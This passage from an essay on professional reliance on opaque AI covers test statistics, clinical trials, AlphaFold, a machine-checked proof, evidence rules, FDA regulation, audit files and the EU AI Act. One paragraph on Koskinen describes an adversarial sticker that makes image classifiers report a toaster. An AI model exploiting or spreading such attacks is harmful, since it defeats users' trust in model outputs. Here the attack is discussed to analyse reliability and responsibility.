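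One such trial, which Ratti and Zuchowski cite, randomly assigned Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists without AI or by radiologists using an AI system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results, which cover about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs without it, and raised no more false alarms. A radiologist can give these figures to a patient who asks why the clinic uses the system, even though nobody can explain how it read her scan.

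The trial measured how well radiologists did with the system, so it doesn't support letting the system read mammograms alone. Grote and colleagues similarly argue that patients benefit only if doctors decide better with the system, which accuracy on a test set doesn't show because a doctor may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

Networks differ from drugs in two important ways. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule today as it did during its trials, whereas a provider can replace a model before its trial is over. A patient can also tell her doctor if her headache persists, but if a network wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, the error may go unnoticed for years. Both differences are reasons to keep testing networks after approval, though neither makes it necessary to know how they work.

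Some writers go further than London and call it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer an interpretable medical system to a more accurate opaque one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable systems against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. A trial like the Swedish one could compare the two kinds of system directly by having doctors use both.

### How many tests a claim needs

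Suppose that a provider says its contract-reading system is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. A law firm tries it on $n$ contracts and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The firm can reject any error rate that would have made a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline rate solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

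because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests without an error | Error rate the tests can support, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | below about 10% |
| 100 | below about 3% |
| 300 | below about 1% |
| 3,000 | below about 0.1% |
| 300,000 | below about 0.001% |

The firm therefore needs about 300 tests without an error to support the provider's claim. If it finds one error, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and the firm needs about 475 tests. Rabanser and colleagues want 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work, and supporting that would take between 3,000 and 300,000 tests without an error.

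The calculation assumes that the firm drew its test cases at random from the same kind of cases it will meet later. When that assumption fails, a good record can miss a serious fault, as happened with the European rocket Ariane 5. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but no number of successful Ariane 4 flights would have revealed the fault, because the new rocket flew differently. Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its horizontal velocity had produced a number too large for the format in which the software tried to store it.

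Grote and colleagues stress that developers can use a test set only once. Suppose that a firm tries twenty systems on the same 100 contracts, and that each is wrong 3 per cent of the time. A given system has a 4.8 per cent chance of making no errors, but if the systems' errors are independent, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty will make none. If the firm buys that system and quotes its perfect score, the score is due to luck, since the system is no more accurate than the others. The same happens when a developer keeps adjusting one system until it passes.

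Repeated tests can also add less than they seem to. If a system always gives the same answer to the same question, 300 runs on 30 questions support only the same 10 per cent limit as 30 tests. A tester who notices only half of the errors has to double the limit. If the provider updates the model, the test count has to start again unless someone can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

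The required number of tests also depends on what an error would cost. Sullivan discusses this under the name of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a hypothesis that turns out to be false. For money, one can put a rough figure on it. If checking an answer costs $c$ and acting on a wrong one costs $L$, skipping the check pays on average only when the error rate is below $c/L$. To support such a rate with clean tests, a firm needs

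$$n \approx \frac{3L}{c}.$$

If a check costs \$50 and a mistake costs \$5,000, relying on a tested record requires 300 tests. If a mistake costs \$5 million, it requires 300,000, and most firms would do better to check every answer.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a right answer. Sullivan describes research on racial bias in US police stops, where the records gave each person's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers thought a third person judging race from the driver's licence photograph might make fewer errors. A system could match the officers' records perfectly and still give a false picture of bias.

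### From the average to the case at hand

A patient wants to know whether the system is right about her. Suppose a melanoma network passed 300 tests without an error, but only 20 of the photographs showed dark skin. For a patient with dark skin, those 20 tests are consistent with an error rate of up to 14 per cent. The more closely a doctor matches the test cases to her patient, the fewer cases she has and the weaker the evidence they provide.

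Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM marketed Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as a success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. Some of the disagreement might reflect different local practice rather than error, but either way, a Danish doctor would have been unwise to cite the American record.

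Forensic scientists have a way of fitting the record to the case. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, describe how an expert uses a neural network to compare a criminal's recorded voice with a suspect's. She first collects other recordings made under similar conditions, such as the same kind of telephone, background noise and language. She arranges them in pairs, some from one speaker and some from two, and the software gives each pair a similarity score. If the two recordings in the case score $s$, the strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio

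$$\text{LR} = \frac{p(s \mid \text{same speaker})}{p(s \mid \text{different speakers})}.$$

A likelihood ratio of 100 means that such a score is a hundred times as likely if the suspect is the speaker as it is if someone else is. The examiner calculates the ratio from some of the pairs of recordings and uses others to test how well the method works under these conditions. She can then tell a court why the test results apply to this recording, although she can't say which features of the voice the network used. Her judgement is still the weak point, because if she overlooks that the criminal was whispering, the ratio may be far too high or too low, and her tests won't reveal the error if they leave out whispering too.

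Paul Humphreys, the philosopher who defined essential opacity, raised another objection to reliabilism: one egregious mistake can be a reason to stop calling a system reliable, even if it hardly changes the average. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, answers that people should trace such a mistake to evidence of reliability that was inadequate, wrong or missing. For example, NarxCare, a program for spotting drug misuse, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, and nobody had checked whether it could tell the pets' prescriptions from hers. Durán takes it as strong evidence of a systematic fault if the same serious mistake recurs when someone reruns the system under the same conditions. He treats a chance mistake as bad luck and lets the system keep its reputation.

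The rerun test suits a machine upset by a stray electrical disturbance, but it works badly for a language model that samples its answers. If the model gives dangerous advice in one reply out of a hundred, the advice will probably not recur on the second run, even though the one per cent risk remains. Ordinary testing would also have trouble with Humphreys's cases. A test of 1,000 cases has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears once in 10,000. A professional who fears a rare disaster therefore needs a safeguard that works without a long record, such as a second person who must approve any irreversible step.

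### Who answers for what the system learned

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a different objection, which would apply even to a system with a superb record. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they have neither the time nor the expertise to check. On a widely held view, this is acceptable because they can trust those colleagues, who are responsible for what they do. A scientist who uses an instrument she doesn't understand trusts its designers, who do. But nobody fully understands what an opaque network has learned, so no one can take full responsibility for it.

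Koskinen illustrates the problem with a small, colourful sticker that researchers designed to make image classifiers report a toaster whenever the sticker was in the picture, whatever else was there. It isn't entirely clear why the trick works, and the classifiers' developers could hardly have vouched in advance that their systems were safe from it. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientists' current practice well but leave out responsibility.

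Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. Parents are usually liable for the damage a three-year-old does, and a child's brain is more complex than any AI system. But this example doesn't fully support his point, because a parent can pay for a broken window without being able to say why the child threw the stone, while a professional owes reasons as well as compensation. His better example is that researchers don't have full insight into their own thinking either, so if responsibility required complete understanding, nobody could be responsible for her own conclusions. Science deals with this through training, peer review and published methods, which let others judge the work without access to the researcher's thinking.

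Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares reliance on opaque AI with a layperson's reliance on doctors and engineers whose reasoning she can't follow. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, which they might establish in other ways. The comparison fits the client's position better than the professional's. A patient can rely on her doctor partly because other doctors can question the doctor's reasoning, but no such group can question an opaque network's reasoning. Duede, a philosopher of science, likewise argues that the grounds for believing deep learning is reliable differ from those for instruments and for experts.

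The most direct answer to Koskinen comes from biology. AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research teams predict structures that experimenters have not yet made public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), AlphaFold2 largely solved the problem for single proteins in the 2020 contest, often with accuracy comparable to that of experiments. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, concludes that scientists need good empirical evidence that the network is reliable in a given context, and trustworthy researchers who carried out the tests properly, but not someone who understands everything the network has learned.

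This seems right about AlphaFold2. The assessors can explain how they scored the predictions and how the contest kept the answers from the teams, and others can blame them if they did it badly. Koskinen could say that they answer only for the test, not for what the network learned. But a chemist who uses a predicted structure mainly needs to know whether it is likely to be correct, and the test bears directly on that.

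Few professions have anything like CASP. Laboratories can determine protein structures, and each contest uses new structures that no developer could have trained on. A company that rejects April never learns how well she would have done the job, so nobody can run a blind test of whether its hiring system was right about her. Ortmann's answer can't be extended to such a system, and Koskinen's objection still applies to it.

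The record also covers only what the contest tested. AlphaFold2's successor, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and other molecules. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the protein researcher couteiral writes that users can't trust it the way they could trust AlphaFold2, because it tends to repeat its training examples and makes egregious mistakes. Berkeley Lab recommends treating the predictions of such models as very useful hypotheses and confirming them by experiment. A drug designer still needs experimental data to know how a molecule binds to a protein.

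### Answers that anyone can check

Some answers need no tested record because they are easy to check. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 could try the prime numbers in order and would succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt, with 89. If she is given the answer, 89 and 97, she can confirm it with a single multiplication.

An answer can be far harder to find than to check. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a mathematician has ten plausible moves at each. There are $10^{20}$ possible sequences to search, but checking a finished proof means following only one. Doubling the length of the proof doubles the work of checking it, while the number of sequences rises to $10^{40}$. Good mathematicians search much more cleverly, but they still spend years looking for proofs that others can check in weeks.

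On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that month, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that he had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, someone reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need almost 24 years to finish it.

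Nobody had to, because the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean breaks a proof into elementary steps, and a small program at its core, the kernel, accepts each one only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) also reports computer checks that confirmed the proof, as well as a 76,000-line version from November 25. Our imaginary reader could read this shorter version in a little over five weeks.

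Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but a mathematician still has to read that statement and the definitions it uses to make sure that it is the Riemann hypothesis. She also has to check that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Both tasks together are far less work than reading 17 million lines. A fault in Lean's kernel could let a false step through, so it helps to repeat the check with separately written programs.

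Checking an answer in this way differs from replicating it. Replicating the proof would mean giving Claude the same problem again and seeing whether it found the same proof. It might find a different proof or fail, but neither outcome would cast doubt on the first one. The check, however, must be repeatable. Anyone with the file and enough computing time can run it and should get the same result each time.

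The Weber case shows the difference on a smaller scale. Multiplying through the fund's published returns exposes Copilot's error, which repeating the query did not. The check takes as much work as the original calculation, but so little that there was no reason to skip it.

A mathematician who has checked Claude's proof in Lean can answer for the theorem without being able to replicate Claude's search, predict Claude's errors or understand how Claude had its ideas. This refutes the second premise for checkable answers, even on the weak reading, which requires only one of these three abilities. But it doesn't show that she may rely on Claude, because after the check she is relying on Lean, whose rules people can read and whose results they can reproduce. This is consistent with the argument's conclusion, under which a professional may take a first guess from any source if she then does the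 work that establishes the answer. Such guesses are far more useful when answers are checkable, because establishing an answer can take much less work than finding it.

### Where checks run out

Most professional questions have no answer that can be checked directly. A dermatologist can have a suspicious mole removed and examined, but this requires a small operation, and the result still depends on a pathologist's judgement. Nobody can check what the house on Cat Island would have sold for in 2004, because nobody sold it that year. One expert can argue from the sales of similar houses that $250,000 is reasonable, and another can use the same sales to argue for a different figure.

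A legal citation is easier to check in some respects than in others. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case cited by a chatbot exists, and that check would have been enough to save the lawyers in *Mata*. She has to read the case to find out whether it supports her point, and look at later decisions to find out whether it is still good law. If the chatbot's answer also includes the claim that no court has ruled the other way, she can confirm it only by searching for such rulings herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

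Tools that draw on real legal databases still make mistakes that are harder to catch than invented cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. Between 17 and 33 per cent of the answers were false or cited a source that did not support them. A lawyer who checked only that the cited cases existed would have missed many of these mistakes. The tests date from 2024, and later versions of the tools may do better.

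### Whether professionals check, and at what cost

Let $F$ be the time a professional needs to do a task herself, $C$ the time she needs to check a machine's answer, and $q$ the chance that the answer is right. If she checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones, she spends $C + (1-q)F$ on average, so using the machine saves time only if

$$C < qF.$$

If a memo takes four hours to write and a system is right 80 per cent of the time, using the system saves time only if checking its memo takes less than 3 hours and 12 minutes. A lawyer who has to reread every case may well take longer than that.

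AI does not always save programmers time. In July 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, although afterwards they thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Three-quarters said they read every line it wrote.

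These were careful people working on their own projects, with tools that are now far out of date. Developers in general seem to be less thorough. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 of them for its *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026). It found that 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar profits from worry about unchecked code, but people are also more likely to overstate their diligence than to understate it. If the figures are roughly right, distrust alone isn't enough to make developers always check.

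Structural biologists seem more cautious, even with AlphaFold's record. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog, reports a survey in which only 6 per cent of them usually or always trusted AlphaFold's results. Laboratory researchers still spent 40 per cent of their time determining structures, down from 47 per cent before AlphaFold. The survey doesn't show how that time was split between checking predictions and working on proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly.

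Professionals can also use a good record to judge how much checking they can safely give up. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so every reading is checked once. Interim results of the Swedish trial showed that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, ecancer reported in January 2026. A clinic can see from the full results what it would lose by reading less. Cancers found between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance.

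## What courts, regulators and professional bodies require

A clinic that has good trial evidence for its system, or a lawyer who has checked every citation, must still satisfy the people entitled to review the work. Courts, regulators and professional bodies decide what those people may ask for. Their rules combine four conditions in different ways: the result can be reproduced, someone understands how the system reached it, the error rate is known, and the professional kept a record of the work.

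### Expert evidence in US courts

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert in US federal court must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges assessing a method consider whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. New York, where Judge Schopf decided *Matter of Weber*, still uses an older test based only on general acceptance.

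The Daubert factors concern testing and error rates, and none requires anyone to know why a method works, so a well-tested black box could do well on all five. Understanding matters more for the last part of Rule 702, because the expert has to connect the method to the facts of the case. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) quotes a federal court that rejected an expert's computer model, finding it insufficient that he was willing to rely on "his own untested conclusion" that the model suited the case. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) goes further and warns that a court may exclude an opinion if the expert doesn't understand how her tool reached its output. This is a law firm's cautious advice to clients, and Rule 702 doesn't state it explicitly.

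Federal procedure also requires a hired expert's written report to give the reasons for each opinion and the facts or data she considered. Goldman's spreadsheet would easily meet this requirement, but Ranson's forgotten queries would not.

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association asked lawyers who use AI to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program on some of her contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read the rest herself, but the opinion doesn't specify how many contracts she must test.

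### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might avoid it by presenting a machine's conclusion without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who reports a facial-recognition match but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if the same conclusion from a human witness would have fallen under that rule.

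The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many objected to the word "machine". The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that, taken literally, it covers any computer printout (WLF, 2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. The US Justice Department also thought that existing rules were enough, and predicted that the new one would "create problems where few problems currently exist", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

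Defence lawyers said that the problems already existed. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee about software that analyses the contents of seized phones. She thought that presenting a plain copy of a phone might not require an expert, but that an AI tool does an expert's work when it searches the copy for patterns or infers who knows whom. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under the current rules a judge could admit the tool's conclusions through an ordinary witness without examining their reliability.

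On May 7, 2026, the committee declined to advance the rule and agreed to study a redraft. The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" rather than machines in general and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

Under the explanatory note to the redraft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. That party can still show reliability by having an expert describe how the system was trained and demonstrate, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The judge should also ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system,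 what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Because reproducibility is only one of several considerations, a system whose output varied slightly between runs would not automatically fail.

The committee planned to discuss the redraft with technical experts and litigators at its next meeting, which Govly (2026) lists for October 15, 2026, in Boston. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* described the purpose as deciding whether the rule was needed at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The committee had calculated that a rule published in the summer of 2026 could take effect in December 2028, so even if officials revive the project, a rule published a year later could not take effect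 before December 2029.

### Does the machine need a human expert?

The committee considered three redrafts, which differed mainly on the role of experts. One always required an expert to persuade the judge that the system was reliable, and another also required the expert to testify at trial. The committee preferred the third, a compromise in which an expert is normally necessary but convincing validation studies might sometimes be enough.

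The main argument for requiring an expert witness is that nobody can cross-examine a program. Its faults may lie in its code or training data, and a technician who only typed in the question can't help a lawyer find them. Jurors may also trust a number too much because it came from a computer. The argument against a strict requirement is that there can be good evidence of reliability without an expert's testimony. Courts already accept distances from Google Maps without hearing from a cartographer, and some commenters thought future systems might be able to validate themselves. A strict rule would also be expensive to follow, and it would apply even to a poor defendant who wanted to use AI output to show his innocence.

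There is a strong case for calling an expert when the kind of evidence is new, even if she can't explain the network. Unlike a printed study, she can answer a lawyer's follow-up questions about who chose the test cases, how many resembled the current case and what happened to the failures.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally prevents a witness from repeating what another person told her, to cover an AI system's output (Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). No current rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The hearsay rule has many exceptions, and Bellin thinks they would separate good AI evidence from bad surprisingly well. The committee had assumed that hearsay law would not help, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the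 original speaker.

### Disclosing tools and prompts

English courts have concentrated on disclosure. Their procedural rules already require an expert to state the substance of her instructions, identify the material she relied on, and say who carried out any test or measurement she used. A judge has now told experts to be open about their use of AI as well, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026). This follows a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales. Disclosure creates a record and lets the other side know to ask about the tool, but it doesn't by itself show that the tool is reliable.

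The prompts can be the most revealing part of that record. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes a $61 million lawsuit over a factory explosion in Texas that killed three people. An expert witness for the manufacturer 3M used ChatGPT to write his report. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, one of his prompts asked it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The opposing lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 per cent of the report. A validation study of ChatGPT would not have exposed the bias in that prompt. Rerunning the prompt would not have exposed it either, because the result would probably have been another report in 3M's favour.

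Ontario's draft rules would let a judge demand more. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, its inputs and prompts, and the evidence that it is valid and reliable. Prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy. Peter Lauwers, the judge who chairs the drafting committee, says courts would not force a party to hand them over but might refuse the evidence if it didn't. He gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's *lack* of productivity with that of colleagues, rather than the employee's productivity. Liu's agents found more winning forecasts after an encouraging sentence, which suggests he is right to worry about how prompts are worded.

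### DNA software and random simulation

Forensic laboratories have long used software whose answers change from run to run. A swab from a door handle may contain DNA from three or four people, and the measurements show a jumble of peaks that many combinations of genetic profiles could explain. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele weigh these combinations and report a likelihood ratio, as the voice examiner did. At each location in the DNA, it has roughly the form

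$$\text{LR} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,P(G_j \mid H_1)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(G_j \mid H_2)},$$

where $G_j$ is one possible combination of the contributors' genetic types, $w_j$ measures how well it explains the peaks, $H_1$ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed, and $H_2$ is the hypothesis that an unrelated person did instead.

There are too many possible combinations to work through exactly, so the program takes a random walk among them. It tends to move towards combinations that explain the peaks better, and the share of time it spends on each one is its estimate of $w_j$. A different seed produces a different walk and slightly different weights.

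Suppose that the walk takes 10,000 steps and, for simplicity, that they are independent. If a combination deserves a weight of 0.4, the estimate has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.005,$$

which is about 1 per cent of the weight. If it deserves only 0.001, the standard deviation is about 0.0003, or 32 per cent of the weight. The answer therefore varies most when the suspect's profile is a poor fit, which is also when his lawyer has most reason to dispute it. The program multiplies the ratios for about twenty locations, so small variations can add up, though not usually enough to matter. If the likelihood ratio is five million on one run and six million on the next, a jury would hardly treat the two differently. If it is close to 1, another run could change which side the evidence favours.

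Laboratories measure this spread before they use a program on real cases. Under 2015 guidelines from a working group of US forensic scientists, they should analyse the same data repeatedly and record how much the likelihood ratio varies. In *A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms used for DNA profile interpretation*, Riman, Bright and colleagues (2024) compared runs at three laboratories with the same input files, software version and settings but different seeds and computers. Changing the computer made no difference, so all the variation came from the simulation. STRmix can also report a lower limit for the ratio that allows for the simulation's spread and for uncertainty about how common each genetic type is, which favours the defendant.

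In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology said that studies must show a forensic method to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate", at levels that suit its use. A method is repeatable if an examiner gets the same result with a known probability, which need not be 100 per cent. The council found that DNA-analysis software had met this standard for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. It also wanted more studies by people other than the software's developers.

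Courts have mostly admitted the evidence, sometimes beyond that limit. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a STRmix result that the trial judge had excluded. The suspect's estimated share of the three-person mixture was 7 per cent, and the software calculated that the evidence was 49 million times as likely if he had contributed as if he had not. The appeals court was satisfied with STRmix's testing, peer review and wide acceptance. *People v. Wakefield*, which Schopf contrasted with Ranson's testimony, concerned TrueAllele. Its answers vary, as Copilot's did, but experts had studied how much they vary and how often they are wrong.

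Defence lawyers have also asked to see the source code. The court in *Wakefield* held that the defendant had no constitutional right to it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), TrueAllele's developer objected that the code had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. A New Jersey appeals court still ordered the prosecution to let a defence expert examine the code under a confidentiality order.

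Reading a program's code can still reveal behaviour that tests miss. New York City's forensic laboratory built the Forensic Statistical Tool, which used fixed formulas instead of a random walk. After a federal judge ordered the laboratory to disclose the code in 2016, a defence expert discovered that the program sometimes discarded data, which its published description didn't mention. The laboratory maintained that this made little difference to the results.

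### Medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. In 2016, Congress created an exemption for software that helps health professionals make decisions. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal, and must make its recommendations to a professional rather than a patient. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

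The last condition is that the user can understand the software, though not every calculation. The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, recommends telling the user in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how its logic works, and how well it performed in validation. A doctor in an emergency has no time to study all this, so software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify. The FDA is more lenient with software that offers only one recommendation, and does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

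The dermatologist's melanoma network doesn't qualify for the exemption, however well its outputs are explained, because it analyses an image. Its maker has to show the FDA that it is safe and effective or, in many cases, as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. Here, performance matters more than explanation. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. The evidence included a trial with 900 patients, in which the system detected about 87 per cent of the cases that needed referral and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others.

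American law therefore lets the maker of a text-based tool either open the tool's reasoning to review or prove its performance to the regulator. The first option only requires that doctors be able to review the basis of a recommendation. Nobody has to show that they do so or that it makes them more accurate. In Jabbour's experiment, explanations did not protect clinicians from biased predictions.

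The FDA also lets a manufacturer plan for updates by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks it foresees. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, if it plans to retrain a network on images from more types of camera, it has to say in advance which test set it will use and what score the new version must reach. The plan keeps the error rate under control, but the doctor may still have to learn which cases the new version gets wrong.

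### Audit files

Auditors, who check companies' accounts, have a form of replication called reperformance, in which they independently carry out a procedure or control that the company's staff originally carried out. If the company's software calculated the interest on 10,000 loans, an auditor can calculate the interest on a sample of them herself. She doesn't need to rerun the software, and rerunning it could repeat its mistakes.

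An auditor's own work must also be open to review. International and US standards require a file that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what she did, what evidence she obtained and what she concluded. Suppose she uses a language model to find unusual clauses in 2,000 leases, and it finds eleven. Recording only that result would not meet the standard. The file should also show which model and instructions she used, which leases she gave it, how many she read herself to test it, and what she did about the eleven clauses.

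This does not require the model to find the same eleven clauses next year. An outsider can follow the auditor's reasoning from the saved output and the sample of leases she read. But if a second run would have found fourteen, the reviewer may fairly ask why one run was enough, and the auditor could answer only by testing how many clauses the model misses.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of the burden on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring systems, such as the one that ranked April, and many medical devices. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give its accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it is going wrong,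 avoid trusting it automatically, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, maintained consistently throughout the system's life.

These duties were due to apply to hiring and other listed uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed that date to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

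"Interpret" in Article 13 could mean that a personnel manager must know why the system ranked April low, or only what a low rank means and how often it is wrong. The Act requires information that helps explain the output only "where applicable", which favours the second reading. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. April could use it to ask the employer for more than "an accredited system ranked you lower". The employer could perhaps comply by giving its own reasons for the decision, without explaining the network's internal workings.

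### Two systems under each regime

One hypothetical system gives slightly different answers on each run, but independent tests on cases like the present one have shown a low error rate and measured the variation. Another always gives the same answer to the same question, but nobody can explain its answers and nobody has tested it properly.

| Regime | Main condition | Validated but variable | Deterministic but unexplained and untested |
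|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 | Reliable method, known or potential error rate, reliable application | Probably accepted, with an expert | Probably rejected |
| Redraft of Rule 707 | Expert explanation or, exceptionally, other proof of reliability | Probably accepted | Rejected |
| Presidential advisers' test for forensic methods | Measured repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy | Accepted | Rejected |
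| FDA exemption | Basis that a doctor can review | Depends on what the doctor can see | Rejected |
| FDA authorisation | Evidence of safety and performance | Probably accepted | Rejected |
| Audit standards | Work that an outsider can follow | Accepted with a good file | Accepted only if the auditor establishes the answer herself |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Interpretable output, human oversight, stated accuracy | Probably accepted | Rejected |

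The second system fails under almost all of these regimes, mainly for lack of testing. If independent researchers tested it and found a low error rate, most of the regimes would treat it much like the first. Only the FDA exemption would still exclude it, because a doctor could not review the basis of its recommendations. Determinism would help a little, for instance if a judge applying the redraft of Rule 707 asked whether anyone could reproduce the output, but none of the regimes requires identical output in itself.

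None of them requires all three abilities that the strong reading of the argument against reliance demands of a professional: to replicate the result, predict the errors and understand the system. They come closer to letting one kind of evidence make up for another, if a person can present it. The advisers' test is strictest about measurement, the FDA exemption about understanding, and the audit standards about documentation.

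A general chatbot is a poor fit for all of these requirements. A DNA laboratory knows which version of STRmix it validated and has to test a major new version before using it on casework. An expert who consulted Copilot in 2024 may not even be able to name the version she used.
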